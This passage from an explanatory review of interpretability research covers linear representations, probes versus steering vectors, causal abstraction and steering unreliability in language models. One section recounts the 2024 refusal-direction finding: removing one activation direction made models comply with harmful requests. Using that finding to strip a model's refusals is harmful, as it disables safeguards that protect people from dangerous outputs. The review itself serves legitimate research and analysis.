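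Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mistake, because language may have a different structure. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has since applied blocks to models that control robots, and reports ones for perception, language, the robot's posture and progress through a task.

### Four meanings of "region"

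| Method | What it treats as a region | How an activation relates to regions |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope view | a group of neighbouring cells with similar linear maps | lies in exactly one cell |
| Minkowski hypothesis | all the weighted averages of a group of landmarks | is a sum of points from several regions |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | a Gaussian cloud | belongs to each by degrees that add up to 1 |
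| Block-sparse featurizer | a subspace, or the cloud of activations inside it | is a sum of points from several subspaces |

A single polytope and a set of weighted averages are always convex, but the other regions need not be. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, the point (11, 2) lies on the far side of region 2 from region 1, but the mixture assigns it to region 1 with 92% probability because region 2 is so narrow horizontally. Region 1 therefore has a part on each side of region 2. Few activations would lie so far out, but Shafran and colleagues warn that a mixture will assign unfamiliar activations to some region even when none fits.

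A subspace is convex, but it extends to infinity and has no boundary where a concept such as pretzels ends. One version of the block-sparse featurizer counts a concept as present when the length of z_g exceeds a threshold. In a two-dimensional block, the concept then covers everything outside a disc. This region is not convex, because it can contain the points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) but not their midpoint. It suits weekdays arranged in a circle, since the centre of the circle doesn't represent any day.

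### Containment among the regions found

The argument for regions began with their ability to contain, overlap and exclude one another, but none of these papers reports testing whether the regions it found do so. Shafran and colleagues came closest by testing whether neighbouring regions have related meanings. They asked GPT-5 mini to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour had the same theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. One neighbourhood, for example, covered several emotions. These results show that related regions tend to lie close together, as related word vectors do, but not that any region lies inside another.

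Mixture models usually give each activation a set of probabilities that add up to 1 across regions, which would hide cases where one region lies inside another. An activation that belongs to a "poodle" region with a probability of 0.9 can belong to a "dog" region with a probability of at most 0.1, although every poodle is a dog. A fairer test would be to draw a contour around most of the dog activations and count how many poodle activations fall inside it.

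For blocks, one could use the inclusion score that Moreira and colleagues defined for trained subspaces. Jerpelea and Ananthram already calculated its numerator, the overlap between two subspaces, but to study blocks that had split a shape between them. The clustering program that Black and colleagues used builds a hierarchy of clusters, which one could compare with WordNet in the same way.

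## What a fair test of linearity must fix, 2025 and 2026

The Othello model represented "mine" and "yours" linearly but not "black" and "white", although the discs and the activations were the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question, because the answer can change with the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data. One word can also cover several concepts, and a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for another. For example, research on gender in LLaMA-2 was about pairs such as "king" and "queen", while the work on Claude 3 Sonnet was about gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question".

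### A definition that a concept can fail

Lee and colleagues propose fixing all of these choices in advance. A claim must name a model, a location in it, a distribution of inputs and a correct label y(x) for each input *x*. It also needs a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the activation, the concept is linearly represented when there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

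average loss between W·h(x) + b and y(x) ≤ ε

For a yes-or-no concept, W is a single direction and b sets the threshold. If the loss counts mistakes, ε is the highest acceptable error rate.

This covers only whether the network forms the representation. To show that the network also uses it, researchers must change the activation and check that the output changes as it would if the concept itself had changed.

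The weekday circle shows how much depends on the label. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle.

| Label for each day | Best result with a linear map |
|---|---|
| one of seven categories | no errors |
| two coordinates on the circle | exact |
| a number from 1 to 7 | explains about 66% of the variation |

If the tolerance is 10% of the variation, the weekdays pass with the two coordinates but fail with the numbers. W can use several directions at once, so the strong form of the hypothesis would need a stricter test. To find out whether a concept has just one direction, a researcher must also limit the number of dimensions W can use.

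### A test plan for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural, linearly. The plan could fix these choices:

| What to fix | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Location | the activation after layer 16, at the last token before the verb |
| Concept | whether the subject is plural |
| Data | openings such as "The keys next to the cabinet", with different subjects for fitting and testing |
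| Loss and tolerance | the share of errors, at most 2% |
| Test of use | give the activation the probe score of a sentence with the opposite number |

In half of the sentences, the noun nearest the verb should differ in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys". Otherwise the probe might detect only the number of the nearest noun. To be 95% confident that the probe's true error rate is below 2%, the researcher can accept at most 12 errors on 1,000 independent test sentences.

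Comparisons with other probes help to interpret a linear probe's score. The researcher could train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model, or on random labels, a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. If a probe can also learn random labels, its success with the real ones is less informative. A nonlinear probe can help explain why a linear probe fails. If the nonlinear probe has a 1% error rate and the linear probe has 10%, the layer contains information that the linear probe cannot fully extract. If both have 10%, the layer may lack some of the information.

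To test use, the researcher records the probe's score for "The key next to the cabinet" and moves the activation for "The keys next to the cabinet" along the probe's direction until its score matches. The model should then prefer "is" to "are", without changing the verb's tense. If the probe passes but the verb does not change, the model represents number linearly at this layer, but the test gives no evidence that the model uses that representation. A failure in either test would count against linearity for this model, layer and concept, but not for others.

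### Probes and steering vectors are different objects

Moving an activation along a probe's direction assumes that the probe can also serve as a steering vector. A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable because both are lists of *d* numbers.

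Suppose that in a simple network, the steering vector *v* and the probe *w* are both (1, 1). A second network multiplies the first coordinate of this layer by 10, and its next layer divides that coordinate by 10 before using it. The two networks always give the same outputs. In the second network, the same step is (10, 1), but the probe that gives the same scores is (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, so steering raises the score by as much as before. But the cosine between them has fallen from 1 to 0.2. In general, if a reversible matrix A changes each activation *h* to A*h*, then

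v becomes Av, and w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works consistently under all such changes. Researchers first have to choose how to measure angles and lengths, as Park and colleagues did with the causal inner product.

A network's design determines which changes of coordinates leave its outputs unchanged. An attention head gives each token two vectors, a query and a key, and compares tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with another's key. Multiplying the first coordinate of every key by 3 and dividing that of every query by 3 changes none of these dot products. But it turns the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The angle between two keys can therefore change while the network's outputs stay the same. Models that mark a token's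 position by rotating pairs of coordinates allow fewer such changes, but one can still rescale each pair separately, which also changes the angles.

KeyDiff, a 2025 method, saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, which depends on the choice of coordinates, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing keys by the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries *q* that occur in practice. This average measures how much replacing one key with the other would change the attention scores, and it does not depend on the coordinates.

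Most of the language-model experiments used the activations passed from layer to layer. Changing the coordinates of keys and queries does not affect these activations, so it is not an objection to measuring angles there. The table, based on an audit by Yao and colleagues, shows which measurements each change leaves unaffected.

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any reversible linear map | the dimension of a subspace, and whether one subspace contains another |
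| Rotation and uniform scaling | also cosines, right angles and nearest neighbours |
| Rotation only | also lengths, steering strength and an autoencoder's reconstruction error |

Every reversible map also preserves containment between regions of any shape, and every linear map preserves convexity. The relations that motivated the use of regions therefore depend less on the choice of coordinates than do the right angles that Park and colleagues found between categories and their subclasses. Boxes are an exception because they depend on the axes.

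One objection is that the angles in a trained network are facts about that particular network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the same angles recur in other training runs.

### The refusal direction as an arrow and as a line

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made models refuse harmless requests, and removing the component along it made them comply with harmful ones.

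Yao and colleagues note that these two experiments use *r* differently. Suppose *r* is (3, 4) and the activation is (2, 1).

| Vector | After adding it | After removing the component along it |
|---|---|---|
| r = (3, 4) | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| 2r = (6, 8) | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| −r = (−3, −4) | (−1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The effect of adding a vector depends on its length and on which way it points. Removing a component depends only on the line through the vector, so it gives the same result for *r* and −*r*. Both experiments worked, but "refusal is a single direction" combines a claim about an arrow with a claim about a line. Describing refusal as a half-space would also require a threshold, which neither experiment measures.

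### Why flexible tools can find anything

Researchers who doubt that every concept is linear still have a good reason to use linear tools, which is that a flexible enough tool can find almost any structure in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm:

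1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record both activations.
2. Apply a reversible map φ to both.
3. In the base, replace the coordinates that are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables with those from the source.
4. Undo φ and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Training adjusts φ to produce as many matches as possible. If φ must be linear, the test assumes that the variables occupy linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, there is always one that matches perfectly, whatever the algorithm. The proof has five assumptions:

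- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Because each activation identifies its input, φ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then computes the algorithm itself, so we learn nothing from the match about how the network computes the answer.

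The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a nonlinear φ, the match was 100% even in models with random weights. φ could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, flexible maps scored over 80% on an untrained network. For an algorithm that only copied the first input, the score stayed at about 50%, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough.

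Linear maps were more informative than the most flexible maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most flexible maps matched almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues regard this as intuitive support for linear representations but cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

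There is also little evidence so far that linear tools miss variables that language models use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store such a variable nonlinearly. The circular representation of weekdays is not a counterexample, because the circle lies in a plane that a linear map can find.

### Testing a curve without assuming the answer

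The theorem applies to maps with unlimited flexibility, so it does not rule out testing specific nonlinear shapes. A circle or a smooth curve has far fewer parameters than the maps that fitted random networks, and it can fail the test. To test a curve for character counts in Claude, researchers could fit it to the activations for even counts, use it to predict the activations for odd counts, and then move activations to the predicted points. If the line breaks changed as expected, the curve would pass a test that a lookup table would fail. The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the model.

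The test data must differ from the training data in more than the exact sentences. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were absent from training.

Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly produces "is" or "are" and has one extra unit that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. Suppose *g* is this unit's value, and later layers produce "are" when another number, *n*, is above zero.

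| Activation | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| the man's, after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap uses an axis halfway between *g* and *n*. It gives the man's activation the woman's position along that axis, which adds 1 to both numbers. Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. Swapping *g* and *n* separately would expose the error, because neither swap changes the verb.

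In a real network, nobody knows these two directions in advance. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. If the planned intervention on singular and plural succeeded, it would therefore need a similar check that the direction that distinguishes the sentences is also the one that changes the verb.

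### When steering goes the wrong way

Steering vectors are the most widely used linear intervention, and they often fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested them on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions. Each question had two answers, such as taking 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, one of which matched the target behaviour. For each set, Braun computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between the activations for the two answers over 250 questions. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions and measured the change in the log-odds of the target answer.

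Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Each raised the log-odds on average but lowered them on 29% to 43% of the questions. For individual sets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. The seven prompt types produced different vectors, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to work well or badly on the same sets, so better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem.

Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed the same way. Differences that point different ways partly cancel out in the average. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

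Braun suggests that steering fails when a behaviour has a nonlinear representation that no single vector approximates well. But differences can also disagree when a single direction does represent the behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate represents the behaviour and the second represents whether the answer is "A" or "B". If the target answer is "A" in half the questions, the differences might be (1, 3) for those and (1, −3) for the others. Each has a cosine of only 0.32 with the average, (1, 0), even though the average is exactly the right direction. An imperfect vector that mostly favoured "A" over "B" could move about half the questions the wrong way, as happened in the worst sets. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues had attributed much of the unreliability to biases of this kind.

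Braun also measured how well the activations for the two answers separated. In the less steerable sets, they overlapped along the steering vector, but other linear classifiers separated them almost completely. This does not show that those behaviours are linear, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, which is too easy a test in 4,096 dimensions. All these findings are correlations from one model and one steering method. Braun concludes that inconsistent directions are the main cause of unreliable steering, but acknowledges that correlations do not prove it.

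### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain unreliable steering while still treating concepts as linear. They assume that every concept has a fixed direction, but not that independent concepts are perpendicular. The step from an activation to one that expresses the target concept is then a sum of contributions from several concepts.

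Suppose the target concept contributes (2, 1) and all the others together contribute (1, −1). The sideways parts, 1 and −1, cancel out, so the whole step is (3, 0). Gao and colleagues call the direction of this step the axis. Steering vectors of (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) are equally close to the axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the others. According to the hypothesis, the first is more likely to bring out the target concept.

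In a space with many dimensions, a steering vector can deviate from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues summarise these deviations in a plane at right angles to the axis, which gives the hypothesis its name. Some sectors of the plane help steering and others hinder it, but the step alone is not enough to tell which. The same step of (3, 0) could also come from a target contribution of (2, −1) and other contributions totalling (1, 1), in which case the opposite side would help.

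The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. When Gao and colleagues reduced the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis, the target concept needed stronger steering to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. They then compared pairs of prompts and found no statistically significant correlation between how similar the steps were and how similar the required steering strengths were (−0.034). The hypothesis predicts this result, but measurement noise could also produce it.

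They also mapped how steering in different directions around the axis affected the probability of a target sentence, and found stable helpful and unhelpful sectors. This is weak evidence for anything beyond ordinary directions, because even an effect that only increased along one direction in the plane would give every circle around the axis a better half and a worse half. The hypothesis also differs less from earlier views than its name suggests, since superposition already allows concepts to have non-perpendicular directions.

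Gao's team and Braun therefore explain the same failures with opposite assumptions about whether concepts are linear, so the failures alone don't show which assumption is right. A more direct test would compare three ways of steering on new questions: adding a fixed vector, applying a linear map whose effect depends on the starting activation, and moving along a fitted curve. If the linear map worked as well as the curve, the fixed vector's failure would not be evidence for a curved representation.
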